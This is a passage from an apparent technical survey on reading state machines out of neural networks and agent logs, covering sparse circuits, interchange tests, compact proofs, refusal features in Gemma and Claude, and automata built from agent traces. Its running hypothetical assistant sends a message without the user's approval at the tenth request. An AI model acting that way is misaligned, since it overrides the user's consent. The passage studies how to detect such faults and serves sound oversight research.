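2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where this determines the closing mark.

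This circuit covers the whole task, whereas the attribution graphs that researchers draw for production models usually explain one prompt at a time. However, the circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges between its four main components and the rest of the network, so these components may have other functions on other text. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data and others did not.

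Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket, for a flat list, or two, for a nested one. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting, rather than counting brackets. The average for two opening brackets falls from 0.2 in ten tokens to 0.05 in 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long nested lists too.

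A machine extracted from short lists would have had two states, flat and nested, and would have agreed well with the model on those lists. It would have been wrong about long lists, and a researcher could not have detected the error from its table, but the circuit showed where to look for it.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading assistant this way. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's value for "type of quotation mark" and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest using this method on one narrow but important set of inputs, such as those that involve refusal or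 deception. The method would suit someone who wants to approve a single behaviour, but the results are preliminary and come from a four-layer model.

A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights can be explained individually. The question matters because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The paper reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained this way, but not in the ordinary models it examined.

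### Swapping values between two runs

Reading a state machine from a network's weights involves a stronger claim than extracting an automaton from its inputs and outputs, because the reading must also identify which internal values carry the machine's state. Causal abstraction is the usual way to make this claim testable. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

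The usual test is an interchange:

1. Run the network on a source input x′ and record the internal value h that is supposed to carry the variable v.
2. Run it on a base input x, but replace its value of h with the recorded one.
3. Make the same replacement of v in the algorithm.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs (x, x′) for which

N(x; h ← h(x′)) = A(x; v ← v(x′)),

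where N is the network's output, A is the algorithm's, and the arrow means "replaced by".

In a recurrent network, the test is informative only if the researcher swaps part of the memory vector rather than all of it. The vector contains all the information the network has kept about the past, so after a full swap the network continues as if it had read x′.

Suppose a recurrent message assistant seems to keep two variables, whether it is waiting and which recipient the user last named. In the base run, the user asks for a message to Ben and then says no, so the assistant is idle. In the source run, the user asks for a message to Anna, so the assistant is waiting. The researcher copies the "waiting" part from the source run into the base run and enters a yes. The proposed machine predicts that the assistant will send Ben's message.

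| What the assistant does | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Sends Ben's message | The part carries "waiting" and leaves the recipient alone |
| Sends Anna's message | The part also carries the recipient |
| Nothing | The assistant does not read "waiting" from this part |

Black-box tests can't separate these possibilities, because no ordinary conversation puts the assistant in this mixed condition.

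The test still depends on the choice of pairs. In the assistant that sends without approval at the tenth request, the memory after one request and the memory after nine both count as "waiting". Swapping them should change nothing, and it doesn't if the next input is a yes or no. The fault appears only if the next input is another request.

Information about one variable is also often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map φ to a layer's values, swap some coordinates of the result and convert back with φ⁻¹. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly everyone uses a linear map, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require one.

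### Many readings of one network

Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. The argument in Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, can be set out in four steps:

1. Researchers accept a reading if its circuit reproduces the network's outputs, or if its interchange accuracy is perfect.
2. For a single network and a single behaviour, many readings meet these standards.
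3. These readings conflict, because they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.
4. Meeting the standards therefore does not show that a reading is the right one.

The evidence for the second step comes from networks small enough for a computer to try every possibility. One such network computes XOR for two bits using two hidden layers of three neurons. The search found 85 circuits in it that each do the task perfectly on their own. Together, these circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit. Méloux and colleagues worked in the other direction by taking two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might implement each one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

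One algorithm for XOR is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". They always give the same answer, but only the first computes "a and b" along the way.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. The search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

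Some of these conflicts are probably mild, since an enumeration of all circuits includes both a small circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra neuron. Researchers could prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different algorithm.

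It helps more to test whether a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. Gao and colleagues did this, and their models did much worse when they disabled only the circuit. That result rules out a second, entirely separate circuit that could have done the task, but it cannot decide between two interpretations of the same nodes. Gao and colleagues concede that fixing the nodes outside the circuit at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need a more demanding one.

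Another reply is that the fourth step is unimportant. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is quite strong for state machines, because the smallest deterministic machine with a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states. All correct readings of the message assistant lead to the same two-state table. An examiner who only needs to check that a yes precedes every send can ignore the disagreement about where the waiting bit is.

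The reply fails if the examiner uses the internal reading to predict behaviour on untested inputs. An XOR network has only four inputs, so all of them can be tested, and rival readings that fit the results make the same predictions. A message assistant has endless possible inputs, so two readings that agree on every tested conversation may differ on the next one, as "this model counts brackets" and "this model averages brackets" do on long lists.

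### Maps that do the work themselves

Sutter and colleagues direct a more radical objection at the interchange test:

1. An algorithm counts as present in a network if some invertible map φ makes the interchange tests succeed.
2. The definition puts no limit on how complicated φ may be.
3. Under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable φ exists for any network and any algorithm.
4. Without a limit on φ, success therefore reveals nothing about the network.

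They prove the third step. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different internal vectors and that every output can be produced by some internal vector. Under the first assumption, a vector still contains the whole input in some form, so a flexible enough φ can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable and put it in its own coordinate. Under the second, φ⁻¹ can pick a vector after the swap from which the rest of the network happens to give the required output. φ then does the computing and the network only encodes the inputs, much as an unrestricted similarity measure can do all the computing in a case-based assistant.

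Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on this task in untrained language models with random weights. They could also fit the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

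The theorem does not apply if only linear maps are allowed. But that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. A researcher who uses only linear maps may therefore miss a real mechanism, but allowing any map risks finding mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a restriction between these two extremes.

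They also found that a perfect fit needed simpler and simpler maps as a language model trained, which weakens the objection. The map's complexity is therefore informative even when its accuracy is not. A researcher could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, and take the result seriously only if the trained network does much better.

The objection also applies unevenly to the readings above. Gao and colleagues interpret single nodes without a map. MIPS uses clusters and a lattice described by a matrix, and the states of van Rossem and Saxe are vectors that lie close together. These methods leave little room for a map to perform computation that is then credited to the network. The risk is greatest when someone starts with a desired machine, such as the two-state table for asking before sending, and trains a powerful map until it fits.

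### Letting a proof judge the explanation

Tests on samples can make a bad explanation look good. Another way to judge an explanation is by what it helps to prove, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The aim is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, such as "at least 95 percent over all inputs". Running the network on every input always gives such a proof without any understanding of the network, but the proof is then as long as the list of inputs. An explanation is useful to the extent that it gives a shorter proof of nearly as good a bound.

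The parity network illustrates the idea. Without insight, checking all sequences of ten symbols takes 1,024 runs, and each further symbol doubles the number. Now suppose someone claims that the network's vectors stay in two small regions, "even" and "odd". To prove the claim, one has to show that

- the starting vector lies in the even region;
- a 0 takes every vector in a region back into the same region, and a 1 takes it into the other;
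- the output is right everywhere in both regions.

The middle item needs four checks, one for each combination of region and symbol. If they all succeed, the network is correct on every sequence, however long. The same step-by-step argument proved the message assistant's table safe, but here it applies to the network itself.

The difficulty is in the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Let eₜ be the largest possible distance from the centre of the region after t symbols, and suppose the checker can prove only that

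eₜ₊₁ ≤ c·eₜ + r,

where r covers small irregularities in the weights. If c is 0.5 and r is 0.01, a distance that starts at zero never exceeds 0.02. If c is 1.5, the bound passes 1 after ten steps and proves nothing more, even if the real vectors never stray that far.

Gross and colleagues tried the approach on small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Checking every input of four numbers from 0 to 63 takes almost 17 million runs. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Writing shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle, as in the example, was that small errors without any pattern add up from one part of the network to the next.

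Later work analysed harder components. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number. They found a shorter way to bound the behaviour of a layer of neurons by showing that the neurons together approximate an integral. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as a complete check and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, while explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound.

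That last result bears on the dispute about rival readings, because the earlier explanations had seemed to fit until trying to prove something with them showed how much they left out. Proofs also discourage over-complicated maps, since a proof that uses a map has to include the work of checking it. They don't guarantee a unique explanation, because two different ones might lead to equally short proofs. All these networks are tiny, and a threefold saving would make little difference to a network with billions of weights.

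### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get the benefit of understanding a network without having to prove how it behaves. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes the plan. A program would take a network's weights and a description of its inputs, and estimate some property of its behaviour, such as how often it does something catastrophic. The estimate can be wrong, but it must not rely on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour.

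The post illustrates this rule by estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other billion numbers are similar, so it gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The alternative assumes that the scores are unrelated and average zero, so the unchecked numbers add nothing to the expected total and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

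ARC has a method for estimating the mean output of simple networks without attention, given normally distributed random inputs. It works out how the statistical properties of the inputs change from layer to layer. On average over random weights, this is more efficient than sampling. ARC conjectures that an estimator at least as good as sampling exists for every architecture.

An estimate from the weights might show that a fault is possible even if no test has produced it. This could help with faults that tests almost never reach, such as the message assistant sending a message without approval at the tenth request.

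But that assistant's weights are not random. Training has given them structure, and the estimator would need a description of it. ARC admits in the post that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. The structure might also be impractical to find from the finished weights alone, so ARC plans to record it as it forms during training. Van Rossem and Saxe did something similar when they followed the states of the parity network from tree to finite automaton, but they had only 100 units to watch and knew which automaton to expect.

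## One behaviour inside a large chat model: declining questions about unfamiliar names

A large chat model has too many units to watch one by one, but researchers can pick one behaviour and look for what produces it. Two groups have done this for questions about people or things the model has no information on. The model can reply that it doesn't know or make up an answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

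### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated functions. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of the model's internal vectors. Ideally, a feature is active only when the text involves one recognisable concept, such as basketball.

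A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such directions. It turns an internal vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from the list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is its activation and b is a constant. Training minimises

(squared error of the rebuilt vector) + λ × (number of non-zero activations).

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at a time but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name a feature afterwards by reading texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation and may not fit every case.

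Because the rebuilt vector is a sum, a researcher can strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction:

x_new = x + αdᵢ.

Researchers call this steering. It tests whether a feature affects the output or merely accompanies it.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They proceeded as follows:

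1. They collected 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata.
2. They had the model complete facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between.
3. They recorded the internal vector at the last token of each name and ran it through existing sparse autoencoders.
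4. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did, or the reverse.
5. They ranked features by their worst score among the four types of name, so a feature had to work for all four to rank highly.

The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responds to names such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

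Famous names are easier to predict, so Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features only track how predictable the words are. In ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the probability of each token (at most 0.07 in any of the three models). They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of the new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
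|---|---|---|---|
| the known-name feature (%) | 6 | 22 | 13.4 |
| the unknown-name feature (%) | 53 | 55 | 76 |

The difference is in the expected direction, and the features work well on clear cases. But at least 41 percent of the songs activated neither feature in the smallest model, and some titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons.

In the steering experiments, the researchers asked the chat versions of the models 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction contributes to declining. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. Both kinds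 of steering had less effect in Gemma 2 9B than in the smaller model.

The steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the vector it changed. The response did not vary smoothly with the strength. Gemma 2 2B normally answers "Berlin, Germany" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, although his name is one of the unfamiliar ones. With steering, it declined at strengths of 200 and 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. The main experiments used strengths from 400 to 550.

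The study also examined attention heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces their attention even to known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore both prompt a refusal and make it harder for the model to retrieve facts. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

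The autoencoders were trained on the models before chat training, yet the features they found changed how often the chat versions declined. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training reused an existing mechanism for recognising names.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder lists the active features but doesn't show how one influences another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these influences in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which they build in five steps:

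1. They train a replacement model, in which 30 million features do the work of the original's neurons.
2. They run one prompt through it. They copy the original's attention patterns for that prompt and add "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered each later feature and the output. The features become the nodes of a graph and their influences become its edges.
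4. They remove the weak nodes and edges and group similar features by hand.
5. They strengthen or weaken groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

One example uses the name Michael Batkin, which the model has no information about. When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, the model apologises and writes that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sport increase the probability of naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features increases the probability of the apology and has the stronger effect.

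The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on chat prompts in general, so declining appears to be the default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features activates them further. This group receives input from a feature for first names of any kind, so the model also seems to treat names as unfamiliar by default.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

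The same mechanism may explain one kind of false answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. The model seems to have answered because the name was familiar. The table lists the interventions.

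| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken known-answer features | Sometimes gives replies such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Still does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
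| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken known-answer features substantially | Declines |

The third result was unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes much larger than the features' normal activations to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They treat changes in the model's output as the strongest evidence, because their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features.

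"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

They regard their results as support for the earlier study, and both groups did find features for familiar and unfamiliar names that affect declining. But the features with the strongest effect differ. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-name feature could produce a refusal even for a famous basketball player, but this failed for Jordan in Haiku. Known-answer features could turn off a refusal in Haiku, whereas the known-name feature did little in Gemma and nothing in Llama. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, features and strengths were all different, but a description of the mechanism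 in one model can't simply be applied to another.

### A simple sum behind the graphs

The account of Haiku can be condensed into a sum. Let D be the default push towards declining, U the push from an unfamiliar name, K the suppression by known-answer features and S the push towards giving an answer. The model declines if

D + U − K > S.

The numbers in the next table are invented, with D = 3 and S = 2 throughout.

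| Situation | U | K | D + U − K | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 2 | 0 | 5 | decline |
| Batkin, K strengthened | 2 | 5 | 0 | false answer |
| Jordan | 0 | 5 | −2 | answer |
| Jordan, U strengthened | 2 | 5 | 0 | answer |
| Karpathy | 0 | 2 | 1 | false answer |
| Karpathy, K weakened | 0 | 0 | 3 | decline |

In this version, the unexpected result about Jordan occurs because the suppression is too strong for an ordinary value of U to overcome. This is weak evidence for the sum, because anyone free to choose the numbers could fit six results. The sum is useful mainly because it predicts that, with these numbers, the model should decline to name Jordan's sport once U exceeds 4. If no strength of the unfamiliar-name features ever produced a refusal, the sum would be wrong.

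### The behaviour as a state machine

Both groups of researchers worked with single questions, so their results support only a machine with one state, which answers if the name is familiar and declines if it is not. To handle a conversation, the machine needs at least one more state, because the user may supply the missing fact. If the user mentions that Batkin plays tennis and later asks which sport he plays, a sensible assistant answers.

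| State | familiar | unfamiliar | user supplies the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| uninformed | answer → uninformed | decline → uninformed | acknowledge → informed |
| informed | answer → informed | answer → informed | acknowledge → informed |

This machine covers one unfamiliar person and one fact, and each additional person would double the number of states. Some of its parts are much better supported by evidence than others.

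| Part | Proposed rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The name is unfamiliar | Shown for clear cases, unknown for names in between |
| Default | Decline unless something suppresses it | Shown on a few Haiku prompts, assumed for others |
| Exception | Known-answer features suppress declining | Shown on a few Haiku prompts, assumed for others |
| False exception | A familiar name has the same effect when the fact is missing | Shown for one question |
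| Memory across turns | A fact from the user permits an answer | Assumed |
| Instructions | Declining takes priority over the requested format | Shown for one prompt, unknown for other instructions |
| Other behaviours | Declining takes priority over them | Unknown |

The trigger is the weakest point, because whether a name is "familiar" depends on the model, not the message. A classifier can recognise a "yes" from the text and its context, but finding out whether "Leo Barnhorst" counts as familiar requires testing the model, and the answer may change when the developer retrains it. The model's features could be used to sort names into familiar and unfamiliar, but the song test suggests that this would leave many names unsorted.

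The alphabet also has too few symbols. Karpathy's name was familiar but the requested fact was missing, and the machine has no input for that combination. Suppose the assistant must never answer without the fact. If the only inputs are "familiar" and "unfamiliar", a checker that equates "familiar" with "has the fact" would pass the machine in its uninformed state. If a third symbol represented a familiar name with a missing fact, its cell would read "answer", at least for the Karpathy question, and the checker would report a violation. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the names for which the model got some facts but not enough, which made the features easier to find but excluded many of the cases that matter here.

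A model may also have information about a mistake it is about to make and still answer. In another Gemma chat model, the same researchers looked only at questions it had answered and found a feature whose activation before the answer helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activation would distinguish them correctly about 73 percent of the time, well above chance. The model evidently did not use this information to decline.

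The model was told to answer the question about Batkin in one word but replied with several sentences, so declining took priority over the format instruction. The interventions did not cover a user who asks for a best guess or for a story in which Batkin is a famous goalkeeper. This is the same feature interaction problem that telephone engineers faced, but here there is no priority table to consult.

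### From one prompt to all prompts

The Batkin graph describes one run of the model. Its attention patterns and error nodes are specific to that prompt and can change with another name or wording, so the edge from "known answer" to "can't answer" may be strong in one graph and weak or missing in another. The fixed attention patterns are a particular problem for this behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature changed what the attention heads attended to, and a graph that holds the attention patterns fixed cannot show this.

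Drawing more graphs would leave some doubt about how widely the mechanism applies. Suppose a researcher picks 100 questions about unfamiliar names at random and gets a satisfying graph for 25 of them. Even if all 25 graphs show the same mechanism and are a fair sample, the mechanism could be absent from up to 11 percent of such questions, at 95 percent confidence. The 25 are probably not a fair sample, because the model may use a different mechanism for the 75 questions that were harder to explain.

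Lindsey and colleagues went further with a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Their replacement model yields "global weights", which estimate how strongly any feature affects any other, independently of a particular prompt. They combined these weights with graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen strongly interconnected features that consistently influenced the model's refusals. Features for specific dangers, such as software backdoors, fed into features for harmful requests in general. The features also fell into several groups, which suggests refusal involves more than a single yes-or-no test.

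Something similar could be done for unfamiliar names, and it would show much more clearly what usually happens. But an average can conceal differences between prompts. If a feature makes declining 30 percentage points more likely on half the prompts and 30 points less likely on the other half, its average effect is zero. A requirement that must hold in every conversation has to cover both halves.

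### A lens averaged over many prompts

An Anthropic study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, goes from single prompts to a general description in another way. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an internal vector in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. To find the directions for a layer ℓ, the researchers compute

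J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the internal vector at that layer and h_final is the vector from which the model reads off its next token. The average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is one fixed map per layer for all prompts, whereas an attribution graph is specific to one prompt but shows which feature influenced which.

Several of the main experiments, which were mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, are relevant to this behaviour, though they do not concern unfamiliar names. In one, the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Information about the language was available for both tasks, but only naming the language relied on the direction that the lens had found.

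A model's statements about what it knows and its decision to decline could likewise depend on different internal values. The earlier work on Gemma 2 2B offers a hint of this. When asked whether it was sure it knew a certain person or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening either feature changed this only moderately. Asking an assistant to describe its own rule for declining would therefore be a poor way to extract it.

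Another experiment compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after chat training. A user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and says that the pain is gone. While the chat model was still reading the user's message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". In the version before chat training, it showed words like "pain" and "now". This fits the idea that chat training connects existing knowledge to the assistant's responses, and that a decision to decline could begin to form as the model reads an unfamiliar name. Testing this would require running the experiment with names.

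It is less clear whether declining depends on the directions that the lens finds. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, recalling simple facts does not involve them. When the researchers removed the most active ones, performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed, but performance on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell well below that of a smaller model. Questions such as "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" are more like those in TriviaQA. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which computations will use these directions. The basic lens also handles only concepts that have a single-token name, and "cannot answer this question" does not obviously have one.

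*J-Space*, an article from outside Anthropic, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. This supports the lens in general but doesn't support any conclusion about unfamiliar names.

### Engineering work or no compact rule

One can read these results as the start of an extraction that mostly needs more work. Features for known and unknown names appeared in three models from two companies, and they worked for players, films, cities and songs. In Haiku, a few groups of features were enough to predict the direction of most interventions' effects. Lindsey and colleagues usually get the overall picture from a readable graph in one to two hours, so a thousand such graphs would take one person about a year, not counting follow-up tests. Better replacement models would leave less to the error nodes, and programs could do much of the reading.

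The other reading is that the behaviour has no compact boundary inside the model. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a false premise in a question, and their default input comes from features for chat prompts in general. Changing the "can't answer" features to alter how the assistant treats unfamiliar names may therefore also change how it corrects false premises. The behaviour to describe might instead be "declining for lack of information", or something broader. Lindsey and colleagues write that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph.

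A small rule could still describe the behaviour of a large mechanism. But as with the small networks, the only evidence for the rule would then be tests of inputs and outputs, which give no assurance that it holds for untested questions.

The two readings imply different results as the number of prompts grows. A researcher could extract the recurring features from 200 questions about unfamiliar names, use them to predict the model's responses to 2,000 new ones, and record the predictions before running the model. The new questions should include namesakes of famous people, fictional characters, and well-known people about whom the requested fact is obscure. If the same few dozen features predict nearly all the responses, the remaining work is mostly engineering, but if each new kind of question requires its own features, there is probably no compact rule to find. The published results make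 the first outcome plausible for clearly famous and clearly unknown names, but they include only one worked example of a familiar name with a missing fact, the Karpathy question.

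## State machines built from the records of language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task in many steps and calls tools, such as a search function or a mail program. The program around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and logs each step. Whoever runs the agent usually has thousands of these records. Passive learning builds a state machine from them. Unlike L*, it never queries the system, so it also works when nobody can run the agent again, but it can learn only from situations that occurred in the logged runs.

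### Merging states in three short traces

Most passive methods start with a tree that contains everything in the log and then shrink it, as von Berg and Aichernig (2025) explain in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*. Suppose the message assistant's log holds three runs, written as input/output pairs:

- request/ask, yes/send
- request/ask, no/drop
- yes/nothing, request/ask, yes/send

The tree has seven states, one for the start and one for each different beginning of a run. It reproduces only these runs. The program then tries to merge pairs of states. Two states conflict if they give different outputs for the same input. If they give the same output for an input, merging them also requires merging the states that follow.

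1. The start and the state after "request" conflict, because a yes produces nothing from the first and "send" from the second. They stay separate, as idle and waiting.
2. The state after the stray yes in the third run can merge with idle. This forces the later states of that run to merge with those of the first run, and no conflict arises.
3. The states after "send" and "drop" have no recorded continuation, so they could merge with either idle or waiting. The program tries idle first and merges them.

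The result has the right two states and four of the table's six cells. The cells for a no in idle and a second request in waiting are missing because the log contains neither case. The machine also predicts unrecorded runs, such as request, no, request, no, request, yes.

No evidence supported the third step. If the program had tried the waiting state first, the machine would have stayed in that state after a send, and a second yes would have sent another message. Some programs score possible merges by how many states they bring into agreement, but the two merges would score equally here.

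A worse error occurs if the third run lacks its stray yes. The idle and waiting states then have no input in common, so they merge into one state that asks after every request and sends after every yes. This machine still reproduces the whole log, but it sends a message after a yes even when no question is open. A log of ordinary use may not contain the stray yes, since people rarely say yes when they haven't been asked anything. L* would have tried that input among its first queries.

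### One state per activity

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, applied passive learning to twelve public collections of agent runs. The agents repaired software, browsed the web, operated computers and phones, or served customers. The method works as follows:

1. Fixed rules turn each message into one symbol, an activity. If the message calls a tool, the activity is typically the tool's name. If no specific rule applies, it is the writer's role and the type of content, such as "user text".
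2. The program puts all the runs into a tree.
3. It merges all states that the same activity leads to.
4. It deletes any merged transition that occurred only once in the log, unless that transition is the only way out of its state.

The third step never checks for conflicts. Each state records only the last activity, so the machine has one state per activity plus a start state. The agents' records were sorted into 6 to 42 activities, so the machines had 7 to 43 states. Their size therefore reflects how the researchers sorted the messages more than how complicated the agents are. The conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* calls the machine "provably minimal", but the full paper proves only that it has one more state than there are activities.

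Cho and colleagues built each machine from 80 percent of the runs and replayed the rest. Fitness is the share of replayed steps for which the machine has a transition. They also trained a classifier to predict which runs would fail. The last column of the table gives the chance that the classifier ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

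| Task and dataset | Runs | States | Fitness | Failure ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support (tau2-bench) | 1,824 | 43 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 8,337 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| Safety benchmark (ATBench) | 1,000 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| Desktop use (AgentNet) | 5,000 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
| Airline support (tau2-bench) | 800 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| Software repair (SWE-agent) | 2,000 | 25 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
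| Desktop use (OSWorld) | 2,166 | 27 | 0.997 | 0.774 |

Fitness was at least 0.997 on all twelve collections, and building a machine took at most about a tenth of a second. But fitness did not help predict failure, because failed runs replayed as well as successful ones. The classifier instead used measurements such as how often the agent visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how long the messages were.

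Cho and colleagues also tested a monitor that watches a software-repair run and can stop it early. After about a third of the run, it scored 0.904 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed failures. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84 percent of the runs failed. In a fairer test of how well the monitor ranked failing runs above successful ones, it scored 0.66 a quarter of the way through.

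The machines did better at predicting the next step. A language model given the machine's likely continuations beat one given typical successful workflows on all eight collections tested, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. The format also affected accuracy, which on one collection was 65.1 percent with a short list of likely next steps in the prompt and 52.2 percent with the whole machine.

### Why high fitness can mean little

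A machine with one state and a loop for every activity accepts every possible run of those activities, so it has a fitness of 1 on any log that uses them but describes nothing about the system. One of the older programs that Cho and colleagues ran for comparison produced exactly this machine. Precision measures how well a machine rules out runs the system cannot produce. The unmerged tree is extremely precise but fails on new runs. Another older program left so many states unmerged that its machine for software repair had 59,510 states and a fitness of only 0.646.

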